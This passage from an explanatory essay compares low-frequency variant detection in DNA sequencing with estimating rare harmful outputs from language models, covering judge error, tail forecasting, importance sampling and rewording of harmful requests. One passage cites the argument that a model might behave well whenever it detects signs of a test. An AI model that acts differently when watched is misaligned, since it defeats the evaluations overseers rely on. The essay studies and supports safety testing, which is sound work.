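Suppose 1% of reads at some position always show the same wrong letter. The expected number of false reads is 3 at 300×, 10 at 1,000× and 30 at 3,000×, the same as for a true variant at 1% VAF. With the thresholds above, such an error has a 3% chance of passing as a variant at 300× and a 67% chance at 1,000×. *DiNAMO* likewise reports that callers mistake more systematic errors for true mutations as coverage rises. *A new approach for detecting low-level mutations in next-generation sequence data* reports that quality scores don't reflect the true error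 rate at these hot spots, so they offer little protection against such errors.

Systematic errors can also arise after the machine has read every letter correctly. Software places each read by matching it to a reference genome. If the read comes from a repeated stretch, or from one that the reference lacks, the software may put it in the wrong place, where its normal letters look like variants. *Towards Better Understanding of Artifacts in Variant Calling from High-Coverage Samples* (Li, 2014) studied these errors in a human genome with one copy of each chromosome instead of the usual two, so any call of two different letters at one position had to be false. The main causes were faulty alignment in repetitive stretches and gaps in the reference. Before filtering, there was one error per 10,000 to 15,000 letters, or 200,000 to 300,000 across a genome. Filtering cut this roughly tenfold with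 little loss of sensitivity.

Extra copies of a stretch of DNA can similarly make an inherited variant look like a mosaic one. Ha and colleagues give the example of an inherited variant on one of a person's two copies. If a cell line gains two more copies of the normal version, the VAF falls from 50% to 25%. Sequencing more reads would measure the 25% more precisely but would not show that the variant was inherited.

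### How the SMaHT benchmark established the truth

Ha and colleagues ran their benchmark for the Somatic Mosaicism across Human Tissues (SMaHT) Network, a US research programme, and published it in October 2026. Five centres independently sequenced the 1:49 mixture of melanoma and normal cells at depths from 170× to 470×. Seven institutions then contributed the twelve calling pipelines.

To score the pipelines, the team needed to know which variants were in the mixture. They sequenced each cell line separately, because melanoma variants are common in pure melanoma cells and much easier to detect there. Four callers proposed 61,649 single-letter variants from short reads. The team then looked for these candidates in long reads, which are easier to place correctly in repetitive DNA, and kept only those that appeared in the melanoma cells but not in the normal ones.

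A single supporting long read was not enough. With about 500 long reads over the two cell lines, the chance that at least one shows a particular wrong letter is

1 − (1 − 0.001/3)^500 ≈ 15%.

Requiring two reads reduced the chance to about 1%. The final reference set had 44,005 single-letter variants and 2,059 small insertions and deletions. For a typical caller, 92% of single-letter candidates were confirmed, but only 63% of insertions and deletions. By comparison, *Characterization of subclonal variants in HG002 Genome in a Bottle reference material* reports 85 real mosaic variants, all at VAFs between 5% and 30%.

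A call outside the reference set could still be a true variant the team had missed, so they listed negative controls, positions where neither cell line showed any sign of a variant or where both shared an inherited one. A call counted as false only if it matched a negative control, and the team left ambiguous positions out of the scoring.

Even so, some of the apparent false calls were real variants. Their VAFs were around 7% to 8%, too high for variants from melanoma cells that made up only 2% of the mixture. The normal cells had acquired these mutations in culture, between the harvest that defined the reference and the later harvests used in the mixture. The team would have counted these correct calls as errors if it had not checked for them. It identified 5,372 single-letter variants of this kind, 2,356 of which appeared in the data from all five centres.

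The reference set still has an acknowledged bias. It lacks most of the variants that all four original callers missed, so the reported sensitivities may be too high.

### What more depth achieved

The binomial formula closely predicted how often a variant would appear in at least one read. Among single-letter variants above 1% VAF, just over 82% did so at 170× and about 99% at 470×. For a VAF of exactly 1%, the formula gives 82% and 99%.

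Calling them was much harder. At about 500×, the pipelines' median sensitivity for variants at 1% to 2% VAF was only about 50%, though nearly all of these variants were in the data. Some had too few supporting reads for any caller to detect them reliably, but the pipelines also rejected variants with reasonable support because those variants resembled errors.

The clearest figures on depth come from a second mixture, of cell lines from six people, which provided about 4.8 million variants at known VAFs. Ha and colleagues ran one caller, Mutect2, on data reduced to different depths:

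| VAF | Sensitivity at 100× | Sensitivity at 300× |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 40% |
| 2% | 39% | 84% |

At 300×, these sensitivities are close to the 35% and 85% that the four-read rule in the first table would achieve. Used alone, that rule would also produce about 35,000 random false calls, so the caller's other evidence is worth roughly three reads. However, this test covered only regions where the sequence is well established, and the team had removed false calls that recurred across samples.

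Beyond 300×, sensitivity barely improved, and the network chose 300× as its target depth. Another caller, MosaicForecast, levelled off at a slightly higher depth. On mixtures the team created in software, its F1 score was 0.15 at 100×, 0.48 at 200×, 0.68 at 300×, 0.75 at 400× and 0.74 at 500×. Ha, Kang and colleagues warn that software mixtures contain simpler errors than physical mixtures do, so these scores may be too high.

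In the 2023 exome benchmark, accuracy levelled off at a higher depth, if it did at all. MosaicForecast's F1 score rose from 0.20 at 125× to 0.38 at 250×, 0.54 at 500× and 0.62 at about 1,000×. The benchmark excluded repetitive regions, where systematic errors are most common, which may be why accuracy kept improving with depth.

Detection in the SMaHT benchmark also depended strongly on location in the genome. Ha and colleagues classed 74% of the genome as easy for short reads, 10% as difficult and 16% as extreme. In the easy regions at 470×, pipelines found about 60% of variants at 1% VAF with a precision above 90%. In the difficult and extreme regions, the F1 score at that VAF was about 0.4, roughly half the score in the easy regions.

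Abyzov (2025), in *Comprehensive benchmarking of somatic mutation detection by the SMaHT Network*, reports evidence against a general limit at 300×. In skin cells sequenced at about 1,360×, the network reliably detected around 60% of single-letter variants at VAFs as low as 0.8%, but only in easy regions of the genome. Greater depth evidently still helps where systematic errors are scarce.

But the same overview shows that a laboratory can improve detection without extra reads. The network aligned 500× reads from the six-person mixture to a pangenome, a reference that combines many people's genomes, instead of the usual single reference. Sensitivity to single-letter variants rose from 48% to 59%, and precision from 79% to 89%. Better alignment improved both, whereas changing a read threshold improves one and worsens the other.

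### Cutoffs, disagreements and replicates

Some pipelines missed variants because they used a fixed VAF cutoff. One discarded every call at 2% VAF or above because the mixture's design implied that melanoma variants would be at 1% or 2%. But measured VAFs vary by chance. At 300×, a variant with a true VAF of 1.5% has about a 30% chance of appearing in six or more reads, for a measured VAF of at least 2%. The cutoff would then remove it because more reads than expected supported it. Ha and colleagues found that this pipeline, and another with a 5% cutoff, often suppressed true variants.

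The pipelines also disagreed widely. When five groups each ran their own pipeline on their own centre's data, every pipeline found true variants that the others missed, thousands in total. The false calls barely overlapped. Keeping only variants that several callers agree on would therefore remove most false calls, but also many true ones. In the 2023 benchmark, no two callers agreed on more than 32% of their calls, apart from two pairs of related methods. Ha, Kang and colleagues also found true variants that a caller detected at a lower depth but missed at a higher one, which should not happen if callers use the additional reads properly.

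Some disagreement between centres is due to sampling. Abyzov reports that 22.7% of the melanoma variants were missing from at least one of the five datasets. In the six-person mixture, 85% of variants at or below 0.5% VAF appeared in at least one of four datasets, but only 4% of these variants appeared in all four.

Ha and colleagues conclude that replicates, meaning repeated sequencing of the same material, may be more cost-effective than greater depth. But when they pooled three 100× datasets from different centres, sensitivity was nearly identical to that of a single 300× dataset. Replicates therefore seem to offer no advantage over greater depth if a laboratory simply pools the reads. Their value is more likely to come from comparing them, since an error in one preparation is unlikely to recur in another.

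Comparing samples from different people catches errors that recur. Ha and colleagues built a filter that keeps a variant only if it has at least two supporting reads in the sample under test and no more than one in an unrelated control sample. The filter removed 50% of false single-letter calls in difficult regions and 59% in extreme ones, while losing 0.3% and 0.1% of the true calls, respectively. Random errors could not explain those figures, because at 300× the chance of two or more reads in the control showing the same wrong letter is only about 0.5%. At least half the false calls in the hardest regions were therefore systematic, and more depth would not have removed them.

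### Why detected variants look too common

A calling threshold also distorts the VAFs of the variants that pass it. Take a true VAF of 1%, a depth of 300× and a requirement of four reads. The expected number of variant reads is three, so the caller reports the variant only when chance produces more than the average. For a Poisson count X with mean λ, the average among reported variants is

E[X | X ≥ k] = λ × P(X ≥ k − 1) / P(X ≥ k).

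With λ = 3 and k = 4, this is 3 × 0.577/0.353, or 4.9 reads. Detected variants with a true VAF of 1% therefore have an average measured VAF of 1.6%. At 2% VAF, where most variants pass the threshold, the average is 2.2%, so the bias is much smaller.

The six-person mixture showed the same bias, with Mutect2 consistently reporting VAFs higher than the true ones, especially for rare variants. Of the variants with a true VAF of 5% or less, only 4.7% had reported VAFs that stayed within the expected range across depths. A laboratory that needs an accurate VAF could sequence the position again and estimate the VAF from the new reads alone, because those reads played no part in selecting the variant.

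### One behaviour, or thousands of combinations

In a language model test, false signals come from the judge. A tester who checks whether a model shows one behaviour on one prompt makes a single comparison, and so doesn't need the geneticist's correction for billions of sites. A test of many behaviours on many prompts does need a correction, but for fewer comparisons than the geneticist makes.

Suppose a tester checks 1,000 prompts for 20 behaviours and draws 300 responses to each prompt. That makes 20,000 combinations of prompt and behaviour. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 3,000 for each behaviour, independently each time, the Poisson calculation from sequencing applies unchanged. To keep the expected number of false findings below one, the tester needs these thresholds:

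| Search | Comparisons | Flags required in 300 draws | Chance of detecting a true rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One behaviour on one prompt | 1 | 1 | 95% |
| 20 behaviours on 1,000 prompts | 20,000 | 4 | 35% |
| Every possible wrong letter in a genome | 9 billion | 7 | 3% |

A rate of one wrong flag in 3,000 harmless responses is optimistic for a judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one in 100, each combination would get three false flags on average, and the tester would have to set the threshold at 13 flags. A prompt with a true harm rate of 1% would reach that threshold only about 1% of the time. In this case, a better judge would help much more than a modest increase in the number of responses.

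A tester who wants only the average harm rate across all prompts can avoid most of this correction by pooling the responses.

The upward bias in the measured frequencies of detected variants should also affect the measured harm rates of prompts listed as dangerous. When Broadwater and Broadwater drew five responses per prompt, any prompt with a harmful response had an observed harm rate of at least 20%, however low its true rate. Drawing new responses to the selected prompts would give a less biased estimate.

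Testers could also use a control sample, giving the same prompts to a model known to be harmless and checking which responses the judge still flags. This is an inference from sequencing, and the parallel is imperfect. An unrelated person's DNA works as a control because it has the same letters at almost every position, so it triggers the same machine errors. A different model writes different text, which may not contain whatever misled the judge.

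## Third view: very rare outputs need estimates that do not wait for them

Collecting more responses or using a better judge doesn't help if no harmful response turns up in the sample. If a prompt produces a harmful response one time in a billion, a tester would have to sample about 3 billion responses to it for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Rates far below what testers can observe still matter when a model has many users. Angell and colleagues point out that if a model gets a million requests a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful response, it will produce about one harmful response a day.

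On the third view, plain sampling becomes impractical once the harm rate falls to about one in 10,000, though this rough threshold depends on how many prompts the tester has. To check their method, Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 responses to each of 313 requests, or 3.1 million responses per model. To have a 95% chance of catching a one-in-a-million harm on each of those requests, they would have needed about 940 million responses per model.

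### Estimating a probability without seeing the event

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, framed the problem in a way that later researchers have reused. They wanted to estimate the probability that a model's output has some property when random sampling within a fixed budget would almost never produce such an output. In their setup, the model always picks its most likely token, so all the randomness comes from the prompts. They built each prompt by drawing tokens independently from a fixed distribution, such as one over Spanish words or code fragments.

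Wu and Hilton defined the rare event as the model's next token being one particular target. They used three tiny models, with one, two and four layers, and eight prompt distributions. They measured the true probabilities by running about 4.3 billion random prompts for each combination of model and prompt distribution, and chose 256 targets with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then gave each estimation method only about 65,500 runs, so plain sampling would usually have produced an estimate of zero.

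They compared two kinds of method. One searches for prompts that produce the target, samples those prompts more often, and corrects for the oversampling. The other, activation extrapolation, records the model's internal values on ordinary prompts, fits a distribution to them, and calculates how often that distribution would produce the target, without searching for a prompt that does. In the better version, the program splits each record into two parts and pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,500 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. This is valid only if the two parts are independent.

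The search methods were the most accurate, and the simplest form of extrapolation barely beat a constant guess. But the scoring helped the search methods. They often returned an estimate of exactly zero, which the accuracy measure can't handle, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted every method's estimates with a curve fitted to known true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that a tester with a real model wouldn't have those probabilities.

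Wu and Hilton worked at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit group that favours the losing approach. The center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) argues that a method that has to find failures cannot assess those that are too hard to find. A model that behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test might never fail during one. Examining its internal workings could still reveal that it would fail under some conditions, and how often to expect those conditions.

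Suppose a catastrophic action requires 20 internal features to be strongly active at once, and each is active on one input in 100. Multiplying the probabilities gives (1/100)^20, or 10⁻⁴⁰, an estimate that no amount of sampling could produce. The estimate is weak because multiplying again assumes that the features are independent. If all 20 always became active together, the true probability would be one in 100.

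Wu and Hilton offer a cleaner case for the approach. A cryptographic hash function turns any input into a scrambled output. Finding an input that gives a chosen output is practically impossible, but the probability of that output can be estimated by treating the function as random. The approach has so far had less success with trained language models. The Alignment Research Center acknowledged that its methods had not beaten importance sampling in experiments. Parulekar and Liu cite later work in which calculation did beat sampling, but on untrained, randomly initialised networks.

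### Forecasting from the worst prompts

A tester can also measure moderately rare harms and extrapolate to rarer ones. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the harm rate for a single prompt its elicitation probability. Much of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few prompts where this probability is highest, so the team tried to predict the highest value among far more prompts than they had tested.

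They used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as the worst flood in a century. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values of a random quantity follow one of three patterns, and the team assumed the one called Gumbel. They converted each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, the Gumbel pattern implies that for high scores

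ln S(ψ) = aψ + b,

which is a straight line. The team fitted a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extended the line.

On the original scale, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p for the worst prompt by the same factor. Suppose a tester tries 1,000 prompts, and the elicitation probability is 10⁻⁶ at the top 1% and 10⁻⁴ at the top 0.1%. −log p therefore falls from 6 to 4, so the factor is two thirds. Two more tenfold increases in the number of prompts reduce it to 2.7 and then 1.8, so the worst of 100,000 prompts should have an elicitation probability of about 10^−1.8, or 1.7%.

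To test their forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for the worst prompt were within one order of magnitude of the true value. Across all test sizes, deployment sizes and models, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% of forecasts must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler forecast that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. The simpler forecast also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

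Most of these tests used a proxy, the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which the team could calculate with a single run of the model, although many other sentences would reveal the same information. They also ran a smaller, more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, drawing 100 to 500 responses to each of 10,000 prompts and checking them for a keyword that indicated harmful content. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, and 75% of the forecasts were correct about whether the worst prompt's elicitation probability would exceed 50%. Much of the drop in error probably occurred because these probabilities were larger, which leaves less room for error on a logarithmic scale.

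The method also assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as the tester, but attackers who adapt to the model's refusals will send different ones.

A later paper casts doubt on how much anyone can learn from a fitted tail. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, studied the tail index, a number that is positive for a heavy tail, zero for a Gumbel-type tail and negative for a tail with a hard upper limit. He scored the toxicity of text from four open models and found three ways to get a false result:

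- In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's input seemed to raise the tail index by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. A standard goodness-of-fit test had raised no objection to the pilot.
- Toxicity scores can't exceed 1, and scores that piled up near the limit distorted the fit. The models' tail indices appeared to be 0.9 to 1.2. On a scale without a limit, they were between −0.18 and 0.
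- Two models seemed to differ when Zhou fitted the top 3% of scores, but not at any of the other four cut-offs he tried.

By Zhou's formula, detecting a difference of 0.1 between two tail indices takes about 1,570 scores above the cut-off for each model, but Jones and colleagues used ten.

Zhou's results only partly undermine the forecasts, and he didn't test elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues assume a tail index of zero instead of estimating it, and their score ψ has no upper limit. Zhou's corrected estimates were also close to zero, which is compatible with the Gumbel assumption. But his point about sample size does apply. Ten scores are too few to show whether the assumption is wrong. Even if it is right, the slope of a line fitted to ten scores has a standard error of roughly 30%. In the example above, an error of that size would change the forecast from 1.7% to about 0.5%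 or 4%.

### How importance sampling works

Extrapolation still depends on prompts whose harm rates are high enough to measure. Importance sampling makes the rare response itself common. The tester draws N responses from an altered model and calculates

estimate = (1/N) × Σ h(x) × P(x)/Q(x),

where h(x) is 1 if response x is harmful and 0 otherwise, P(x) is the probability that the original model would write it, and Q(x) is the probability that the altered model would. Both probabilities are easy to compute, because each is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens. The ratio P(x)/Q(x) is the response's weight. It corrects for how much more often the altered model produces that response.

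Suppose a model can give two harmful answers to a prompt, A and B, with a total probability of one in 10,000. The table compares two altered models, each of which gives a harmful answer half the time:

| | Original model | Good altered model | Bad altered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.00002 | 0.1 | 0.4999 |
| Probability of B | 0.00008 | 0.4 | 0.0001 |
| Weight of A | – | 0.0002 | 0.00004 |
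| Weight of B | – | 0.0002 | 0.8 |

With the good altered model, 500 draws contain about 250 harmful responses, and the estimate is 250 × 0.0002/500 = 0.0001, which matches the true rate. Its typical error is about 4.5%. Plain sampling would need 5 million draws to get an error that small.

With the bad one, 95% of samples of 500 contain no B, and the estimate is then about 0.00002, five times too low. If B turns up once, the estimate jumps to about 0.0016, 16 times too high. The method is still unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions is exactly right, but a tester who runs it once will usually underestimate the risk.

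Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the error into two parts. If r is the share of the altered model's responses that are harmful, the variance of the estimate, divided by the square of the true rate, is

(1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r],

where D measures how far the altered model's mix of harmful responses departs from the original's. In the example, r is 0.5 for both altered models. D is zero for the good one and about 3,200 for the bad one, so the sums in brackets are 1 and about 6,400. For plain sampling the figure is 10,000. The bad altered model produces harmful answers 5,000 times as often as the original, yet it saves only about a third of the draws.

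Judge errors can distort the estimate even more here than in plain sampling. A harmless response from the good altered model has a weight of about 2, so one that the judge wrongly flags counts as much as 10,000 truly harmful ones.

### Harmful answers from "safe" models

Before trying importance sampling, Angell and colleagues ran their brute-force test on four other open models besides Llama 3.1 8B. They used the StrongREJECT requests without any jailbreak, meaning wording designed to trick a model out of refusing. The table shows the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer:

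| Model | One greedy response | 10,000 random responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The two columns differ in both temperature and number of draws, so extra sampling may not explain all of the increase. Llama 3.1 8B looked safer than Qwen2.5 7B in small samples, where it gave harmful answers to fewer requests, but the order reversed after about 1,000 responses per request.

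For importance sampling, the altered model had to give harmful answers often while otherwise staying close to the original. Pushing it further towards harm produces more harmful responses but makes the weights more uneven. Angell and colleagues limited this unevenness in two ways. They mixed in some of the original model's token probabilities, so that the altered model could still write anything the original could. They also let the original model finish responses that the altered one had begun, because tokens that the original model writes cancel out of the weight. They tuned the settings on a tenth of the requests to minimise the error, then used them for the rest.

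With 1,000 draws per request, most of the method's estimates agreed with those from 10,000 plain draws. For harm rates around one in 10,000, 500 draws were enough. The method also worked for flattery and made-up facts, on 20 prompts each, and it helped most where the behaviour was rarest.

These checks provide little evidence about rates below one in 10,000. The comparison left out every request that had no harmful response in 10,000 plain draws, and a tester would need the method most for those requests. Even one harmful response in 10,000 draws gives a poor reference rate, because its 95% interval runs from 0.00025% to 0.056%.

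The most troubling result is that rewording a request can greatly raise the estimated probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues asked another model, xAI's Grok-3, to rewrite each request in 25 ways, keeping the meaning and adding no tricks. It refused four requests and rewrote the other 309. One of those 309 was a request for ways to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. The estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was 5 in a trillion for the original wording and 1.5 in 1,000 for the worst rewrite, about 300 million times higher.

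Nobody could check a figure as low as 5 in a trillion, and it may be far too small. The higher figures have better support. The highest of 25 estimates tends to be too high, for the same reason that detected variants look too common, so the team checked by drawing new responses with plain sampling. On a subset of 100 requests with 100 draws each, Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the worst rewrites. The figures were 5% and 31% for Phi-4, and 17% and 64% for Qwen2.5 7B.

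A precise harm rate for one wording therefore says little about what will happen when the next user asks for the same thing differently. To predict the risk from new wordings, the team used the spread of harm rates across all the rewrites. If F(t) is the share of tested prompts with a harm rate of at most t, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds t is

1 − F(t)^n.

For example, if 1% of tested prompts have a harm rate above 10%, there is a 63% chance that 100 new prompts will include at least one such prompt. Angell and colleagues calculated F from 30% of the 7,725 rewrites, and its predictions for the other 70% were close. This was a fairly easy test because the random split put rewrites of the same request on both sides. Unlike the fitted tail of Jones and colleagues, the formula can't predict a harm rate higher than the worst one in the test set.

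### Events as rare as one in a billion

Yang and colleagues studied much rarer but much simpler events. They trained a separate altered model for each event, starting from either GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) or a version of Gemma 2 (2.6 billion). The training rewards a signal that tends to rise as the event becomes more likely, and penalises the altered model for drifting from the original. It needs no examples of the event, whereas the method of Angell and colleagues needs examples of the behaviour to build the altered model and harmful responses to tune it.

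They tested 319 events, some as rare as one in a billion. Most were events in which a given token appears somewhere in the response, because their true probability can be estimated accurately from ordinary responses. At every step, the model assigns that token a probability, whether or not it draws it, and adding up these probabilities until the token first appears gives the estimate. There is no similar shortcut for estimating the probability that a response is harmful.

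For events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in 100 million, in responses of 50 tokens, about 1,100 draws were enough to estimate the probability to within a factor of ten 95% of the time, while plain sampling needed 92 million. Training used another 38,400 responses per event, and including training reduced the advantage over plain sampling from about 84,000-fold to about 950-fold. The reported gain of more than 800-fold also covers stricter accuracy targets and responses of 10, 30 and 50 tokens.

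The gains shrank as the events became more complex. The largest saving, including training, was 35-fold when three given tokens had to appear in a set order and 11-fold when they could appear in any order. A harmful answer is probably more like these events than like a single token, because a model can express it in many ways.

The same tests give some support to the one-in-10,000 line. For a three-token sequence with a probability of about one in 10,000, training made the method use more than twice as much compute as plain sampling. At about one in 33,000, it used slightly less. The break-even point would differ for larger models and for testers who can reuse one altered model for many prompts.

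The method in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman and colleagues, 2026) starts from one response, repeatedly changes part of it, favours changes that raise a chosen score, and then corrects for that bias. It does not involve training an altered model. The paper's experiments mostly concerned the readability of stories from a small model. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on single-token events, it estimated moderately common ones well but never produced an event rarer than about one in 100,000, even with 38% more computing than their own method used. Yang and colleagues were testing a competing method, however, and single-token events differ from the graded scores in the original experiments.

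Parulekar and Liu use multilevel splitting, which replaces one very rare event with a series of fairly common ones. If reaching level k requires passing all the levels before it, then

P(event) = P(level 1) × P(level 2 | level 1) × … × P(event | last level).

The program starts with many samples, keeps those that come closest to the event, copies them, varies the copies at random without letting them fall back, and repeats. If it keeps one sample in ten each round, nine rounds are enough to reach an event with a probability of one in a billion.

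They applied this to Wu and Hilton's single-token problem, varying the model's internal values instead of its prompts. The search methods often returned zero for the rarest targets, and splitting largely avoided that. When overestimates and underestimates counted equally, splitting did better than the older extrapolation method on two of the three models and about equally well on the third. The older method did better when underestimates counted for much more, because it tends to overestimate. Splitting relies on a fitted distribution of internal values, and Parulekar and Liu traced some of its worst underestimates to a poor fit in the tails.

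### Long responses, closed models and missed routes

Importance sampling gets harder as responses get longer, because the weight is a product with one factor per token. If the original model were 1% more likely than the altered one to choose each token, the weight would be 1.6 after 50 tokens and about 21,000 after 1,000. In practice some factors are above 1 and others below, so they partly cancel, but the weights still vary more as responses get longer. Yang and colleagues tested responses of at most 50 tokens. Angell and colleagues tested single replies from models that don't write out their reasoning first, and give formulas but no results for reasoning models and conversations. An AI agent working on a software task may write many thousands of tokens, and no one has shown that these methods work at that length.

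Importance sampling also requires more access than plain sampling. Testers must compute the probability of each response under both models, and the existing methods alter the model itself, which requires its weights. Angell and colleagues suggest that a future version could require only the ability to write the start of the model's response and see its token probabilities, but many commercial services don't offer that either. For now, the method is mainly usable by developers and by testers of open models.

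The most serious problem is an altered model that, like the bad one above, almost never takes the most common route to harm. A usual check on importance sampling is the effective sample size, which for the harmful responses is (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each response's weight. In the 95% of samples that contain no B, all the harmful responses have the same weight, so the effective sample size is 250 out of 250 even though the estimate is five times too low. Yang and colleagues warn that a tester can't tell from the observed weights whether the altered model has missed a route.

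Plain sampling doesn't have this problem. If 10,000 plain draws contain no harmful response and the judge is reliable, the harm rate is probably below 0.03%, whatever routes to harm exist. An importance-sampling estimate of 5 in a trillion has no comparable upper limit. A tester could report both figures and repeat the importance-sampling estimate with a differently altered model. If the two estimates differ by more than chance would explain, at least one is wrong, but even if they agree, both may have missed the same route.

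Geneticists also change what they sample through targeted enrichment. They use molecular probes to pull out the genes of interest before sequencing, so that most reads cover those genes. The probes capture variant and normal copies about equally, so the VAF barely changes and the results need no reweighting. Enrichment is therefore closer to choosing which prompts to test than to altering the model. Some laboratories also selectively amplify the variant copies. The share of variant reads then no longer equals the VAF, so they have to adjust for the amplification with a correction like the one in importance sampling. A laboratory can tell when a probe fails to capture part of a gene because few reads cover it, but a tester has no similar measure of coverage to show when an altered model misses a route to harm.

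## What counts as an error when a model is sampled

A sequencing error is a read that misreports its molecule. If the molecule has a G at some position and the machine reports an A, the A carries no information about the tissue. A harmful response from a language model is not an error in this sense, because the model did write it and a user could have received it. The tester wants to measure how often such responses occur, so it counts even if the next 999 responses are harmless.

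A variant caller is therefore right to ignore a single odd read, but a tester who ignored a single harmful response would discard the finding. The main reason to doubt such a response is that the judge may have mislabelled it.

Lowering the temperature makes a model's responses vary less, but it also changes the harm rate itself, so a test at temperature 0 can't show how often users will see harmful responses at temperature 1. A more accurate sequencing machine, by contrast, leaves the tissue's true VAF unchanged and brings the measured VAF closer to it.

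### Three sources of variation

Two tests of the same model can give different harm rates because the model wrote different responses, because the judge mislabelled some of them, or because something went wrong in running the test.

| Source of variation | Counterpart in sequencing | Effect of drawing more responses |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own randomness | The mix of variant and normal DNA copies in the tissue | The measured rate settles near the true one |
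| Judge error | Base-calling error | The measured rate settles on a wrong value |
| Faults in the test run | Contamination of the sample | The fault remains until someone finds it |

Contamination means that DNA from elsewhere has got into the sample. Another person's inherited variants then appear in a small share of the reads, as mosaic variants do, even if the machine reads every letter correctly. In a model test, a length limit may cut off a response before its harmful part, or someone may leave the temperature at the wrong setting. The measured rate will then be wrong even if the judge labels every response correctly.

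Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, measured such a fault while testing how often language models recommend films, toys and businesses that are missing from a given catalogue. A judge model checked the titles in batches, and when it left a title out of its reply, the program recorded that title as missing. This happened with 1.0% of titles. The measured rates for films were only 0.6% to 2.7%, so if the fault was as common among films, it could account for a large part of those rates.

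A judge can also fail to return a label. *UDHRBench* (2026), a human rights benchmark for language models, reports that one judge's built-in safety filter blocked it from labelling some responses, disproportionately the ones that violated rights. A tester who dropped the unlabelled responses would underestimate the rate of violations.

### How judge error changes the measured rate

Let θ be the harm rate, r the judge's sensitivity and f its false positive rate. Out of n responses, nθ are harmful, and the judge flags a share r of those. The other n(1 − θ) are harmless, and the judge flags a share f of those. Adding the two groups of flags and dividing by n gives

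measured rate = rθ + f(1 − θ).

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) use this formula at the image-sharing platform Pinterest in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. Each day, their system estimates the share of views that went to content that breaks the platform's rules. Although the system covers users' posts rather than model responses, the measurement problem is the same because a language model labels a large sample in which violations are rare.

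In their example, θ and f are both 0.1%. With a sensitivity of 90%, a sample of 100,000 items contains 100 violations, and the judge flags 90 of them. It also flags about 100 of the 99,900 harmless items. More than half of the flags are false, and the measured rate is 0.19%, almost twice the true one. The table extends the example to other rates, with the same judge throughout:

| True rate | Measured rate | Share of flags that are false |
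|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1% | 1% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 0.19% | 53% |
| 0.01% | 0.11% | 92% |

The false positive rate matters so much because it applies to nearly every response, while sensitivity applies only to the few harmful ones. As a fraction of the true rate, the error in the measured rate is

f/θ − (1 − r + f).

Missed harms can lower the measured rate by at most 100%, but false positives raise it by about f/θ, which grows without limit as θ falls. At a true rate of 0.1%, cutting the judge's sensitivity from 90% to 50% lowers the measured rate from 0.19% to 0.15%. Doubling its false positive rate to 0.2% instead raises the measured rate to 0.29%. Pinterest's engineers therefore adjust their judge's instructions to get as few false positives as possible while keeping sensitivity above a set level.

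The formula also sets an upper limit on f. If a judge is more likely to flag a harmful response than a harmless one, the measured rate can't be lower than f. Broadwater and Broadwater's judge flagged 0.63% of Gemma's responses, so its false positive rate in that run was at most 0.63%. If f was zero and the judge's sensitivity was the 76% found in the human check, the true harm rate was 0.83%. At that sensitivity, the formula alone allows any true rate from zero to 0.83%, but a rate near zero is unlikely because the human confirmed most of the flags in the check.

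### Which way judges err

Judges' false flags often follow a pattern. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of safeguards for models that process audio, people rechecked 500 responses without seeing the judge's labels and found 43 false flags and 3 misses. In all 43 false flags, the model had refused the request and then explained the danger or suggested a legitimate alternative, and the judge had flagged the response because of its topic. A model that refuses in this style will keep triggering false flags, much as systematic sequencing errors recur at one position. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* lists other biases that appear distinct from random noise, such as a preference for longer responses and for responses from the judge's own model family.

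Other judges mostly err by missing true cases. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026), the judges made at most 3 false positives in 200 checked trials (1.5%) but missed many of the "state-aligned" answers they were meant to detect. The researchers therefore treat their measured rate of 10.91% as a minimum. That is reasonable when roughly one answer in ten is a true case. If only one in 1,000 were, a false positive rate of 1.5% would make the measured rate far too high.

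The same caution applies to *UDHRBench*, because a judge that seems lenient on a benchmark can still greatly overestimate the rate of a rare harm. Three of the four judges had more misses than false flags, and one of them, Fanar, had about 14 misses for every false flag under one set of instructions. If half the test cases were violations, the same error rates would give about 70 false flags for every miss when 0.1% of outputs are harmful.

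### The Rogan–Gladen correction

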